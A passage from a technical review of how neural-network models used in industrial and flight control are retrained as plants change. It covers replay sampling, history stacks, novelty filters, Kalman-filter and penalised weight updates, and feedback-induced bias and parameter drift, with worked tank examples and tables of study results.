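anomaly records, or about one every 31 batches. After 1,000 updates, the network will have trained on about 32 of them, and more than 460 will never have come up. Very old records suffer from dilution too. As *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) points out, if the number of draws stays the same while the store grows, the chance of picking any of them keeps falling.

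A fixed mix of old and anomaly records avoids this. But if half of each batch, or 32 records, comes from the anomaly, then over 1,000 updates the network trains on each of the 500 anomaly records about 64 times, and on a typical old record 0.03 times. With so much repetition it may overfit, learning the noise in those readings as well as the change in the plant. Five hundred consecutive readings from one incident may also be so similar that they carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent readings. Reducing the anomaly's share to a tenth of each batch cuts the repetition to about 13 times per record.

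Rajput, Schram and colleagues, in *Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators*, tested training on a mix of old and new data, using real records from the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their network learns to reproduce normal beam-current signals, and a monitor can use it to spot abnormal ones, but it does not control the beam. They trained it on 1,000 records from each of 14 machine settings, in the order the accelerator had used them. When they trained only on the newest setting, the average error across all settings so far stayed low for the first five settings and then rose. When they added stored records from earlier settings, the error remained steady.

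Sometimes there are too few new records for any mix to work well. Ghobrial and colleagues note that a system may have only one or two examples of a new situation. The usual remedy, they write, is to add these examples to the original training set and fully retrain the network, which is cumbersome during operation. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural controller with a backup controller, also reuses its original training pool.

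Priority by error picks out the records that the network currently gets most wrong. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* gives a version based on rank, where the record with the largest error has rank 1:

probability of drawing record i = (1/rank of i)^α / sum of (1/rank)^α over all records

If α = 1 and the 500 anomaly records have the 500 largest errors, they will account for 47 per cent of all draws, or about 30 in each batch, without anyone having to mark them as anomalies. However, the record with the largest error will alone account for 7 per cent of draws, or more than four in every batch. If that record describes the changed plant, its error will shrink and its rank will drop as the network learns. If it is a sensor glitch that contradicts the other records, its error may stay large, and training will keep reusing it. *Intrinsic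 Motivation Driven Intuitive Physics Learning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises a similar concern about small buffers that fill up with badly predicted experiences, since a model may overfit to the most random of them.

Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed-size random sample of the whole history. If there is room for 10,000 records, the first 10,000 are all kept. After that, the nth record enters with probability 10,000/n and replaces a randomly chosen one, so every record so far is equally likely to be in the sample. Just after a change in the plant, records from after the change therefore make up about as small a share of the reservoir as of the full history.

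Yang and colleagues compared several of these rules on a simulated walking robot. They either halved the strength of its actuators or disabled one actuator, then continued training. The table gives the average score after the change (higher is better) over five runs. The mix in the last column is a buffer designed to keep a broad range of past experience.

| Change in the robot | Full history | Newest 10,000 records | Diverse mix |
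|---|---|---|---|
| Strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternating between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old records and retraining only on a recent window helped a lot after a large permanent change. It did considerable harm when the old conditions kept returning, and it also did harm when nothing had changed. The effect also depended on the size of the change. In a separate set of runs, the recent window did better than the full history when the actuators kept 50 per cent of their strength, but worse when they kept 60 per cent. A reservoir of 10,000 records did worse than the full history in both the permanent and the alternating case, so the recent window's advantage did not come simply from storing fewer records.

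The diverse mix looks like the safest choice in the table, though its lead over the recent window after permanent changes is small enough to be noise. On a second simulated robot, the diverse mix gained less than the recent window after permanent damage (111 points against 184) but also lost less when conditions alternated (42 against 126). With a different learning algorithm, the recent window gained almost nothing after permanent damage and still lost points when conditions alternated.

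In a study by Yang and colleagues, detecting a change was easier than choosing which data to use for retraining. They estimated actuator strength from the robot's commands and joint movements. When the strength was permanently halved, their detector flagged the change within one episode in all five runs. A rule that used the same estimates to choose between the full history and the recent window picked the better option in only three of the five. Across 24 recorded histories, it picked the better option in 19.

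### Keeping the most informative records

Concurrent learning, a method from adaptive control, selects records by how much information they give about the unknown quantities. It keeps these records in a short list called the history stack and uses the whole list at every update. The stack held 20 records in the simulations by Parikh and colleagues. *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation for Adaptive Control* (Nezvadovitz, 2017) describes the update as a sum of two terms. One uses the current tracking error to keep the plant on its intended path, and the other uses the model's prediction errors on the stored records to move the estimates toward their true values.

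In the tank equation, A · dh/dt = c·u − k·√h, suppose that c and k are unknown. The valve opening u and the square root of the level, √h, are the known values that multiply them, and engineers call this pair the regressor (the minus sign makes no difference here). With the level in metres, the regressor is (1, 0) when the tank is empty and the valve is fully open. It is (1, 0.1) when the valve is fully open and the tank holds 1 cm of water, and (0, 1) when the valve is shut and the water is 1 m deep.

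The records (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are nearly the same. The target is c for the first and c − 0.1k for the second, so k is ten times the difference between the targets, and any noise in that difference is also multiplied by ten. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each constant directly.

A single number expresses this contrast. To obtain it, multiply each regressor by itself to form a small matrix, add up the matrices, and take the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. (For matrices of this kind, it equals the smallest singular value, the term that some authors use.) For (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the sum has 2 and 0.01 on its diagonal and 0.1 in the other two places, so

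smallest eigenvalue = (2.01 − √(2.01² − 4 × 0.01)) / 2 ≈ 0.005

For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1. The number measures how closely a wrong model can fit the records. If the estimates of c and k are too high by 0.05 and 1, the predictions for the first pair of records are each off by 0.05, and the squared errors add up to 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. With the second pair, the prediction for the draining tank is off by 1.

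Kamalapurkar (2016), in *Online Output-Feedback Parameter and State Estimation for Second Order Linear Systems*, replaces an old record in a full stack with a new one only if the swap raises the smallest eigenvalue. In the tank, replacing (1, 0.1) with (0, 1) would raise the smallest eigenvalue from 0.005 to 1. A month of steady operation would add nothing, because every reading would repeat the same regressor.

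Under this rule the smallest value never falls, so the plant has to vary enough only once. Traditional methods require it to keep varying throughout learning. Kamalapurkar notes that this variation takes energy, can fatigue the machinery and often conflicts with the aim of holding the plant steady. Parikh and colleagues add that engineers can check the smallest value while the plant runs. If the plant has not varied enough, this value stays at or near zero, a sign that the records cannot determine the constants.

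The mathematical guarantee covers models whose unknown constants enter as simple multipliers. In a typical neural network, only the last layer's weights enter this way.

Faulty data are a more practical problem. Nezvadovitz warns that when the method's assumptions fail, an incorrect record can appear informative. Suppose the stack holds (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the level sensor briefly reads 1 m when there is only 1 cm of water, producing the false regressor (1, 1). Replacing (1, 0.1) with it raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.005 to 0.38, so the rule accepts it. The error then stays in the stack until a swap can raise the eigenvalue above 0.38.

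The rule also ignores a record's age. If the stack holds a very informative record from before the drain narrowed, newer records may never displace it, and it will keep biasing the estimate of k toward the old value. Engineers would have to clear the stack after a known change in the plant, or let records expire.

*Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* applies a related idea to large replay buffers. It scores each record by its distance from the centre of the buffer, which is essentially the same distance that monitors use to flag unfamiliar inputs. A high score can therefore be a reason both to distrust a record and to train on it more often.

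### The gas-separation study

In the gas-separation plant simulated by Rebello and colleagues, the stored data all came from fresh sorbent and the normal feed gas, so no sampling rule could have made them adequate for retraining. The ageing experiment shows that the conditions under which engineers collect new data matter a great deal.

The trigger added up the relative shortfall in methane purity, cycle by cycle:

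I = sum of max(0, (r − y)/r)

where y is the purity in a cycle and r the purity reached after the last optimisation. Retraining started when I reached 0.20, which corresponds to 20 cycles at 1 per cent below the reference or 40 cycles at 0.5 per cent. Unlike CUSUM, this sum has no allowance for noise and never falls. The simulation had no measurement noise, but on a real plant, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent would reach the threshold after about 100 cycles without any change at all.

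After the jump in carbon dioxide, retraining on 43 new samples brought purity back above the required 90 per cent. The feed gas changed only once, so those samples came from the same condition the plant would face afterward.

The sorbent keeps ageing while the network retrains. The trigger fired 47 cycles into the sorbent's 160-cycle decline, when purity was still 91.8 per cent and about 65 cycles, or 14 hours, remained before purity would have crossed the limit. For the whole-range data, Rebello and colleagues drew the sorbent's capacity at random between its current 85 per cent and its final 50 per cent, and for the final-condition data they set it to 50 per cent in every trial.

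| Retraining data | Predicted purity (%) | Purity at the end of ageing (%) | Carbon dioxide fed per cycle (mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 83.3 | 387 |
| Whole remaining range | 95.4 | 88.6 | 325 |
| Final condition only | 93.3 | 92.6 | 219 |

With data from the final condition, the optimiser cut the carbon dioxide fed in each cycle roughly in line with the sorbent's remaining capacity. The plant stayed within its specification except for one cycle just after the settings changed. Methane output was about 2 per cent lower than with the settings from the whole-range data. Those settings gave a purity of 98.3 per cent at first, but it fell steadily and was below the limit for the last 44 cycles, despite a safety margin of 4.3 percentage points instead of the usual 2.

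The nearly equal errors on held-back samples did not show this difference. Because the network had no input for the sorbent's capacity, two trials with the same settings but different capacities gave it identical inputs with different target outputs, and it could learn only a compromise between them. The held-back samples tested how well it had learned that compromise. At the end of the ageing, when only one capacity mattered, its prediction was off by 6.8 points, 12 times the held-back error. The held-back sets, with ten samples in one case and nine in the other, were also too small to support a fine comparison.

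The better option's main weakness is that it assumes the engineers know how far the ageing will go. It would also be hard to carry out on a real unit. A simulation can set the sorbent's capacity to 50 per cent, but an operator whose sorbent is still at 85 per cent cannot run trials at 50 per cent, and would need a physical model or records from an older unit. The result may not apply to a network that, unlike this one, moves valves from second to second.

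If the changing condition can be measured, adding it as a network input removes the contradiction between records. Rajput and colleagues do this with 21 accelerator settings. They point out that this cannot account for unmeasured causes such as wear, which is the difficulty in the ageing experiment.

Lower error on held-back data can accompany worse control. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) describes controllers that had to hold the firing rate of a simulated population of nerve cells at a target. One group of prediction networks had held-back errors of about 1.4 spikes per second, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for another group. Yet the controllers that used the more accurate networks tracked the target worse over most of the range tested, by up to 1.86 spikes per second.

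### Keeping abnormal data out

The methods described so far aim to include records of the changed plant in training, but a filter proposed in NASA-funded verification work could exclude them. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V is verification and validation), Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues put a novelty detector in front of a network that learns during flight, to block or permit abnormal data before the network could train on them.

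One study used a simulator of an F-15 aircraft with NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System. Twenty times a second, the network received a record of sensor readings, including speed, altitude and angle of attack, together with three targets. Each target was the difference between two estimates of how the aircraft responds to its controls, one computed from in-flight measurements and the other from a network trained beforehand. A failed sensor could therefore corrupt the targets as well as the inputs.

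The detector finds the smallest sphere that encloses the normal data, after a mathematical transformation that lets the boundary follow an irregular shape. It treats anything outside the boundary as novel. It needs no examples of failures for training, which is useful because nobody can list every possible failure in advance. Liu and colleagues trained it on 800 records, or 40 seconds of normal flight. They then simulated a tail surface stuck at 3 degrees and, in another run, an aileron with half its area missing. The novelty scores jumped when each failure began and rose higher for the damaged aileron.

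Yet the network had to learn from these abnormal records, and in the same simulated failures it did train on them. Measures of its error on them spiked at failure and, for the stuck tail surface, returned almost to zero within about 50 records, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer for the damaged aileron. If the detector had blocked every novel record, the network would have kept supplying corrections for an undamaged aircraft.

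Blocking updates on abnormal data makes sense when an abnormal reading is more likely to come from a failed sensor, a forged signal or a passing disturbance than from a change in the plant, and when the network updates too quickly for anyone to check the data first. The aircraft or plant must be able to manage without these updates for a while. Training on abnormal data makes sense once independent evidence, such as a second sensor, a maintenance log or a deliberate test, shows that the plant has changed and will stay that way.

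Until they have that evidence, engineers can keep abnormal records in a separate store instead of deleting them or training on them. Engineers at the gas plant had 14 hours to find the cause, but there may be only seconds after an aircraft loses half an aileron. The aircraft's designers therefore have to decide before the flight which abnormal data the network may use.

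## How the network's weights are changed

After choosing the data, engineers must decide how much training may change the network's weights. The old errors remain if the weights hardly change, but the network may lose abilities it will need again if they change too much. Four methods for controlling this change are common.

| Method | New data needed | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Most | Longest | With little data, the network learns the noise |
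| Fine-tuning all weights | Little, if the plant is still similar | Shorter, but longer after a large change | Forgetting conditions that are missing from the new data |
| Updating selected weights | Little, even one record at a time | Short and steady with a Kalman filter | The selected weights may be too few to express the change |
| Penalising changes to important weights | Little, plus a measure of each weight's importance | About as long as fine-tuning | Holding on to behaviour that is no longer right |

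### Retraining from scratch or fine-tuning

In *Using the Subset Extended Kalman Filter to Adapt Pre-Trained Neural Network Models*, Hammond, Korgel and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with retraining from scratch, using a simulated mass on a damped spring. They trained a network on one such system, changed the mass, stiffness, damping or applied force by 10 per cent, and adapted the network with 10 to 1,000 new samples. With 10 samples, retraining from scratch gave about 6.6 times the error of fine-tuning. With 1,000 samples, the two methods did equally well.

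Another experiment used real hardware, a small box with two heaters and two temperature sensors. The network was trained on a simulated year of operation, then adapted with between half an hour and 24 hours of real measurements. Retraining the network from scratch gave only about 1.5 times the error of adapting it, and only one of two statistical tests detected the difference.

These results depend on the old and new plants obeying equations of the same form over roughly the same range. A water tank with scale in its drain meets that condition, but a tank with a new overflow pipe halfway up its wall does not, because the pipe adds a flow that the old equation lacks.

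Retraining from scratch can overtake fine-tuning once enough data have accumulated. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier comparison of building models in which this happened after a year of new data, though it covered only one pair of buildings. They also simulated family houses over five to seven years, comparing repeated updates with a single round of fine-tuning at the start. Their best method for repeated updates improved on the single round by 28 per cent, or by 35 per cent when the houses were renovated or their occupancy changed.

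A small amount of new data can be enough to retrain a controller if it comes from the right operating conditions. The simulated flow controller in *Deep Model Predictive Control with Online Learning for Complex Physical Systems* began with 150,000 training points generated with random control inputs. Each later update used only 500 points, half of them mirror images of the measured ones, yet both the tracking error and the control effort fell. The new points came from close to the states the controller was trying to reach. In a more chaotic version of the flow, ten times as much data from random inputs had made no clear difference. However, the researchers tested the updates only in the most regular flow and left chaotic flows to later work.

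### Choosing which weights to update

Updating only some weights leaves the rest of the network unchanged and gives training fewer ways to fit noise. Engineers who adapt image-recognition networks often retrain just the last layer, since the earlier layers detect edges and textures that most pictures share. Networks that predict how machinery behaves have no known division between general and task-specific layers. In the spring and heater tests, the standard gradient methods changed weights in every layer.

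Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model*, compared updating only the last layer with updating every layer, using records from a 660-megawatt thermal power plant. Their network predicted a pressure difference in the flue gas for monitoring and did not control the plant. An update began when the daily error had exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row. With five-day batches of data, the error was 0.040 after updating the last layer and 0.067 after updating every layer. With eight-day batches, updating every layer gave the lower error, 0.038 compared with 0.054. More data may support changes to more weights, but these figures come from one episode at one plant. The paper also recommends combining several networks for the five-day batches, although the error it reports for that method, 0.056, is higher than the error from updating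 the last layer.

The Subset Extended Kalman Filter selects a new subset of weights to update at every reading. Hammond and colleagues (2025) adapted it from a method engineers use to estimate a machine's state from noisy measurements. The filter treats the network's weights as the unknown quantities. It stores a variance for each weight, which measures how uncertain the current value is, and a covariance for each pair of weights, which measures how their errors are related. A weight with a large variance can change a lot in one update.

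Suppose the filter maintains a network that predicts the level in the tank. Each new record goes through the following steps:

1. The network predicts the level, say 200 cm.
2. The filter subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the sensor reads 204 cm, the error e is 4.
3. The filter calculates the gradient of the loss for every weight and selects the weights with the largest gradients. Suppose it selects one, and raising that weight by 1 would raise the prediction by 2 cm. This sensitivity is H = 2.
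4. The filter computes the gain, K = P·H / (H²·P + R), where P is the weight's variance and R allows for measurement noise. With P = 0.5 and R = 2, the gain is 1/4 = 0.25.
5. The weight increases by K·e = 1, and its variance becomes (1 − K·H)·P + Q = 0.25 + Q.

The corrected prediction is about 202 cm, so the filter has removed half the error and treated the other half as noise. The small constant Q keeps the variance from shrinking to zero, because the network could no longer learn if it did. When the filter selects several weights, P becomes a matrix and the same formulas apply in matrix form.

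The researchers tried two selection rules. One selected a fixed share of the weights, such as the 5 per cent with the largest gradients. The other selected every weight whose gradient exceeded a limit set during the original training, so a larger error led to more changes. Both rules make the matrix smaller. For a network of 9,247 weights, the full matrix has about 85 million entries, and selecting 5 per cent of the weights reduces this to about 0.2 million.

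### The filter against fine-tuning

Hammond and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated systems. The first was a single test equation. The second was a chemical reactor in which one reaction constant rose by 65 per cent over 36 hours, and the third was a diabetic patient whose sensitivity to insulin fell by 40 per cent in a year. The fourth was a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and it went through five different faults. The filter updated the network at every new record, whereas fine-tuning started when the error passed a threshold and trained the network on a recent window of data.

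The table gives the error and the average time per update. The error is the mean absolute error for the test equation and the mean squared error for the rest.

| System (number of weights) | No update | Fine-tuning, all weights | Filter, all weights | Filter, 5% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test equation (41) | 0.122 | 0.0028 in 0.033 s | 0.0009 in 0.001 s | 0.0009 in 0.001 s |
| Reactor (419) | 0.736 | 0.029 in 0.19 s | 0.012 in 0.22 s | 0.012 in 0.22 s |
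| Patient (1,574) | 0.060 | 0.064 in 0.54 s | 0.012 in 0.47 s | 0.032 in 0.29 s |
| Cracker, fouled heat exchanger (9,247) | 0.779 | 0.176 in 1.3 s | 0.168 in 0.74 s | 0.174 in 0.57 s |
| Cracker, higher pressure drop (9,247) | 58.4 | 0.300 in 3.2 s | 0.445 in 0.77 s | 0.342 in 0.62 s |

The filter was clearly more accurate than fine-tuning on the three smaller networks, but its advantage nearly disappeared on the cracker. In the three faults that the table leaves out, the two methods' errors were within about 3 per cent of each other when both updated all the weights. The filter usually took less time, although full fine-tuning was slightly faster on the reactor.

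Fine-tuning did better when the pressure drop in the cracker increased. According to Hammond and colleagues, the plant changed abruptly and then stayed in its new condition, so the recent window soon represented it accurately. The margin was small, with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals, and fine-tuning took five times as long as the filter did with 5 per cent of the weights.

In the patient test, fine-tuning was slightly worse than leaving the network alone, probably because ordinary variation was enough to trigger it. Fine-tuning started at an error of 0.06, which was below the network's average error of 0.063 on its own training data. Each update then trained the network on no more than the last 50 minutes of a year-long change.

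The evidence for updating only a few weights is weaker than the evidence for the filter. In the smallest network, which has 41 weights, changing two at a time (5 per cent) worked as well as changing them all. For the patient, though, updating 5 per cent of the weights gave 2.7 times the error of updating all of them. In the reactor test, the reported errors for updating all, 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the weights agree to five digits, so the selection may not have taken effect. Combining selection with ordinary fine-tuning did not help either. In the reactor test, fine-tuning 1 per cent of the weights took almost seven times as long as fine-tuning all of them and left a larger error.

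The filter's speed advantage also depends on how the methods are compared. In the 2025 study, the filter made one pass over each new record, while fine-tuning made up to 50 passes over the recent window. In the 2026 tests on a simulated spring, Hammond and colleagues ran each method until it stopped improving, and the filter took about 8.5 times as long as Adam, a standard gradient method. The gap was widest for networks trained from scratch. Accuracy was similar across methods on the spring but differed on the real heaters, where the filter's allowance for sensor noise probably helped.

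### The faulty sensor

One of the cracker's five faults was a drifting sensor for the flow of heavy naphtha, a petroleum product. The filter adjusted the network until it predicted the faulty readings, as would happen with the slipped sensor on the water tank, and the measured error fell from 0.200 to 0.165. Fine-tuning also wrongly fitted the network to the faulty readings, with an error of 0.169.

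Hammond and colleagues concluded that updates should be combined with fault detection and data checks. They also suggested that the pattern of gradients across the weights might help locate a fault, but left that idea for later research. The filter makes data checks harder to fit in because it learns from each record as soon as the record arrives. None of the four networks controlled its plant, so the study did not test what would happen if a controller acted on the false predictions. Hammond and colleagues noted that using the filter in a control loop would require a stability analysis.

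### Penalising changes to important weights

Another way to limit forgetting is to let every weight move but charge more for moving the ones that mattered to earlier predictions. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation. *Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring Based on Image Load Signatures and Continual Learning* (2025) gives its formula:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) · sum over all weights of Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

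Here wᵢ* is the weight's value after the earlier training, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance is usually the average squared gradient over the old data, as *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) explains. If the old predictions were sensitive to a weight, its gradients were large, so changing it adds a large penalty.

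Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the loss on the new data is (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², which is zero when the weights add up to 3. The first weight has an importance of 9 and the second has an importance of 1. With λ = 2, the total loss is lowest at w₁ = 1.05 and w₂ = 1.47. The important weight moves one-ninth as far as the other, but the sum reaches only 2.53, so nearly half the error remains. Reducing λ to 0.2 brings the sum to 2.92, but the important weight then moves about 1.7 times as far as before.

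*Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an alternative measure of each weight's importance, which adds up how much changes to that weight reduced the loss during the original training. This avoids a separate pass over the old data. The study also combines the penalty with a replay buffer, mixing 32 old records into each training step.

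In tests on image recognition, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. For control tasks, however, *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that a controller trained with the penalty forgot less than one trained without it but still lost performance on earlier tasks, and that adjusting the penalty's settings made little difference.

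The penalty can also hold back weights that need to change. If scale permanently narrows the tank's drain, the weights that represent drainage have to change, but they were probably important to the old predictions, so the penalty resists the change. Consistent with this, Raisch and colleagues describe a study of electricity demand in which elastic weight consolidation was one of the two best methods overall, but plain training on new data coped best with sudden changes. The penalty is therefore most useful when the old conditions are likely to return.

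### Lifelong learning for recurrent models

Bonassi and colleagues designed their lifelong-learning method for predictive control with recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, so their outputs depend on the plant's recent past. When the plant is constant or slowly varying, the method adjusts the existing weights. If the plant moves to operating conditions that the network cannot represent, they suggest using a larger network, but they did not develop or test a way to train one. The method also has no rule for telling the two situations apart, so engineers have to judge which one applies.

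For the slowly varying plant, the method runs once every N time steps and looks for the weights that minimise

cost = sum of (measured − predicted output)² over the last N steps + μ · (distance from the previous weights)²

This penalty treats all weights alike. The method keeps no older records, so it retains what the network learned before only through the previous weights. A small μ lets the network fit the latest data closely, including the noise, while a large μ keeps the weights near their previous values.

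Bonassi and colleagues proved that the weights converge to the correct ones if μ is less than two-thirds of δ, a number that measures how strongly an error in the weights affects the predicted outputs. When μ is half of δ, the squared distance from the correct weights shrinks by at least a fifth at each update. As with the history stack, the plant's state has to vary, because δ is zero when the state is constant, and then no positive μ satisfies the condition. The proof also assumes noise-free measurements, a plant whose dynamics do not change and a single correct set of weights. Neural networks generally violate the last assumption, because swapping two neurons within a layer rearranges the weights without changing the output.

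Some of these assumptions did not hold in the test on the simulated reactor. The reaction constant drifted over 100 seconds while the method retuned the network's 724 weights. The best setting used ten time steps per update, or one second of data. It cut the average error by 77 per cent, but the remaining error was still five times the error before the change. The results also differed greatly between outputs. The table gives mean squared errors in units of 0.00001.

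| Output | Before the change | After it, old weights | After it, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of A | 1.36 | 46.74 | 9.33 |
| Concentration of B | 1.06 | 77.16 | 13.60 |
| Liquid level | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.81 |
| Temperature | 2.53 | 2.72 | 4.26 |

The update more than doubled the error in the level and raised the error in the temperature by more than half. A controller whose main task was to hold the level would therefore have received a worse model, even though the average clearly improved. The test measured only predictions and did not include a controller that used them. Bonassi and colleagues also warn that the optimisation may become too slow for larger networks.

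An update can also remove properties that engineers built into the original network. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) describe ways to train recurrent networks so that the effect of the starting state fades and similar inputs lead to similar predictions. A predictive controller's stability guarantee may depend on one of these properties. The paper lists how to train the network further on operating data without losing them among the problems that deserve more research.

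### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Penalizing weight changes or limiting step size keeps the new weights close to the old ones, but it doesn't limit how much the controller's behavior changes. A small change in the weights can therefore still be unsafe.

Suppose x is a plant's deviation from its target, which grows by 20 per cent at each step if left alone. A minimal network with two weights produces the correction u:

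x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −w₁·w₂·x(t)

The table starts from a deviation of 1.

| w₁ | w₂ | Each step multiplies x by | x after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 21 | 0.990 | 0.007 |
| 0.009 | 21 | 1.011 | 237 |
| 0.210 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.007 |

The controller's behaviour depends on the product of its weights, so the large second weight magnifies any change in the first. Lowering the first weight by 0.001 makes a stable controller unstable, but moving from the first row to the third changes the weights about 20,000 times as much and leaves the behaviour exactly the same.

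Testing single actions would show little of this difference. At x = 1, the first two controllers' corrections are −0.210 and −0.189, but feedback applies that small discrepancy 500 times.

Full-sized networks behave similarly. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) varied a single weight in a trained network that made a simulated humanoid walk. Performance over 1,000 steps changed in sudden jumps, partly because a run ended whenever the humanoid fell. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found good and bad controllers very close together in weight space when networks had learned to copy an expert's actions. The training loss varied smoothly over the same region, so it could not be used to locate the bad ones. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) traces such sensitivity to chaotic plants, in which tiny deviations grow exponentially. Performance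 can then vary so jaggedly with the weights that no small step reliably improves it.

Limiting the size of updates can still help. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), a cap on the size of each weight update kept performance high in all three runs at every setting tested, on tasks where the reward drops suddenly once the actions cross a boundary. The paper notes, however, that the cap applies to the weights and not to the resulting change in the actions. To limit the change in behaviour, engineers have to compare the old and new controllers' actions, preferably over long closed-loop runs, or prove in advance that every set of weights within a certain region is safe.

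## How feedback distorts learning and lets parameters drift

A controller helps produce the records its network later learns from. If it reacts to disturbances, the records can make its actions look useless or even harmful. Records from a plant that the controller holds steady contain little information about how the plant responds, and a network that keeps adapting to them is prone to parameter drift.

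### Actions that react to disturbances

Suppose rain falls into the water tank and nobody measures it. A storm adds 10 litres a minute, and the controller responds to the rising level by cutting the valve's inflow by 8 litres a minute, so the tank gains 2. In a lighter shower the rain adds 5, the controller cuts 4, and the tank gains 1. Both records show the tank filling as the valve closes. A network trained on them would learn that cutting the inflow by 4 litres adds 1 litre to the tank, and a controller that relied on this network would close the valve to raise the level.

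More storms would not correct the mistake, because the rain and the valve's response always occur together and training attributes the rain's effect to the valve. If the controller cancelled the rain's effect completely, the valve would appear to have no effect.

A rain gauge would solve the problem by giving the network the missing input. Without one, engineers can add random valve movements unrelated to the rain. A least-squares fit then puts the valve's strength at 51 per cent of its true value if these movements vary as much as the rain does, and at 92 per cent if they vary three times as much. The bias also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. A brief splash is over before the valve moves, so it adds noise to the records but does not link the valve to the inflow.

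Recording data with the controller switched off would avoid the bias, but Lippi notes that this is often impossible with a plant such as a balancing humanoid robot, which needs a controller to stay upright. Some training methods therefore accept only models that the known controller would stabilise. In a simulation, Lippi estimated the bias by comparing the network output's correlation with the existing controller's actions to its correlation with the intended path. The first correlation was only 0.041 times the second. Lippi takes this as evidence that the network had absorbed some of the noise, but the effect looks small, perhaps because the simulated noise did not last long enough for the controller to react to it.

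### When steady control leaves little to learn

Even without disturbances, feedback can make it impossible to separate the plant's behaviour from the controller's. Take a plant whose deviation x from its target grows by 20 per cent a step if left alone, and write its model as

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. If the controller always applies u = −0.7x, each deviation is half the previous one, and any pair of constants with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits the records perfectly. One such pair is a = 0.5 and b = 0, which describes a plant that settles by itself and is unaffected by its controller. If engineers believed this model and switched the controller off, the deviation would grow sixfold in ten steps. Running the plant for a while with u = −0.9x would expose the error, because the new records would fit only if a − 0.9b = 0.3, and only the true constants satisfy both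 equations.

Better control makes learning harder in another way. When a controller keeps the tank's level within the sensor's noise, the records contain mostly noise. Lippi calls this the "Identifiability Trap": a controller that stabilises the plant removes the movement the network needs to learn how the plant behaves.

Control theorists call the missing condition persistent excitation. In the tank, it means that the smallest eigenvalue, which engineers use to judge a history stack, must stay above a fixed positive value over every time window of a given length. The condition is harder to check for neural networks. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs zero for all inputs on one side of a boundary, so records from that side carry no information about its weights. In *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions*, Lekang and Lamperski derived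 geometric conditions that guarantee persistent excitation for networks with one hidden layer. They showed that a plant can meet these conditions while tracking a reference, and the estimates in their numerical example converged to the true values.

### How a parameter drifts and then bursts

One adjustable number is enough to show parameter drift. Let the measurement be

y = θ·φ + d

where φ is how far the tank's valve has moved from its usual opening, θ is the valve's strength, y is the measured change in flow, and d is a small constant error, such as an offset in the flow meter. The network holds an estimate of θ, written θ̂, and predicts θ̂·φ. The residual is therefore

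e = (θ − θ̂)·φ + d

and each gradient update changes the estimate by γ·φ·e, where γ is the step size. Updating stops when the residual reaches zero, which happens when

θ̂ − θ = d/φ

The estimate has then absorbed the meter's offset. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the valve's movement determines how wrong the estimate becomes and how quickly it gets there:

| Valve movement φ | Final error in θ̂ | Updates to cover half the distance |
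|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 13,900 |

If the valve's true strength is 1, an error of 1 means that the network's estimate is twice the true value. At one update a second, the estimate takes almost four hours to get halfway to that value. During that time the residual falls from 0.01 toward zero, so a monitor would show the model improving.

The error becomes visible when the valve has to make a large movement again. Suppose φ returns to 1 after the estimate has drifted all the way to 2:

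| Update after φ returns to 1 | Residual | Error in θ̂ after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.12 | 0.07 |

The first residual is 99 times as large as the meter's offset. It shrinks quickly because the large valve movement that exposes the error also provides the information needed to correct it.

When a controller acts on the estimate, errors in the estimate also affect the plant. If the estimate of the valve's strength is twice the true value, the controller will move the valve only half as far as it should. If the offset had the opposite sign, the estimate would sink toward zero, and a controller that divides by it would move the valve too far. The resulting oscillation, an episode of what control theorists call bursting, can excite the plant enough to correct the estimate. The plant then settles, and the drift starts again.

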